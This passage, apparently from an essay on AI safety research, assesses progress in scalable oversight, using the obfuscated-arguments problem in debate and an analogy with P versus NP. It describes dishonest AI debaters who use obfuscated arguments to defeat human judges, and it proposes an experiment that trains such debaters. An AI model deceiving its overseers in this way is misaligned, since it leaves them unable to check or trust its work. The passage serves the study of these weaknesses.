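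The standard for safety can rise too. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 might count as less safe than GPT-2 because it is capable enough to help design a weapon. Supervision that was good enough for GPT-2 could be inadequate for GPT-5, even with the same error rate.

But the problem of obfuscated arguments has lasted without getting harder. Barnes and Christiano described it in 2020, using people's debates about physics and a puzzle about factoring a number, and better language models haven't made either example more difficult. Researchers' solutions so far need extra assumptions, such as stable arguments.

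The P versus NP problem in computer science shows that a field can learn a lot about a question without answering it. In 1971, Stephen Cook posed the question of whether every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, is also quick to solve. It is still open. Theorists have since identified thousands of problems for which a fast method would give a fast method for everything in NP. They have also proved that several broad families of techniques can't settle the question. The same field produced the theory of interactive proofs, the source of debate's central analogy.

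Many results in complexity theory show that a problem is hard if an unproved assumption, often P ≠ NP, is true. If the assumption turned out to be false, the proofs would still be valid, but they would no longer show that the problem is hard. The theorems about debate could lose their usefulness in the same way if real arguments turn out not to be stable.

Obfuscated arguments have a role similar to the results that rule out techniques for P versus NP, though the evidence for them is weaker. Barnes and Christiano had a recipe for such arguments and a small set of physics questions, not a proof that every form of debate must fail. P versus NP also has a fixed statement and an agreed standard for a solution, whereas the meaning of scalable oversight has widened and there is no agreed test for solving it. Complexity theorists can wait another fifty years for an answer without much harm, but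 companies are already using systems whose work people struggle to check.

The evidence that knowledge is accumulating is clearest for reward models and for how debate can fail. The ability to supervise work that people can't judge seems to have stagnated, although some improvement may be hidden because the work to be supervised gets harder as models become more capable. The most informative experiment would train debaters to win, let the dishonest ones use obfuscated arguments, and compare the 2018 rules with the 2025 rules using the same models and judges. If the newer rules worked better, the gain could not have come from more capable models.
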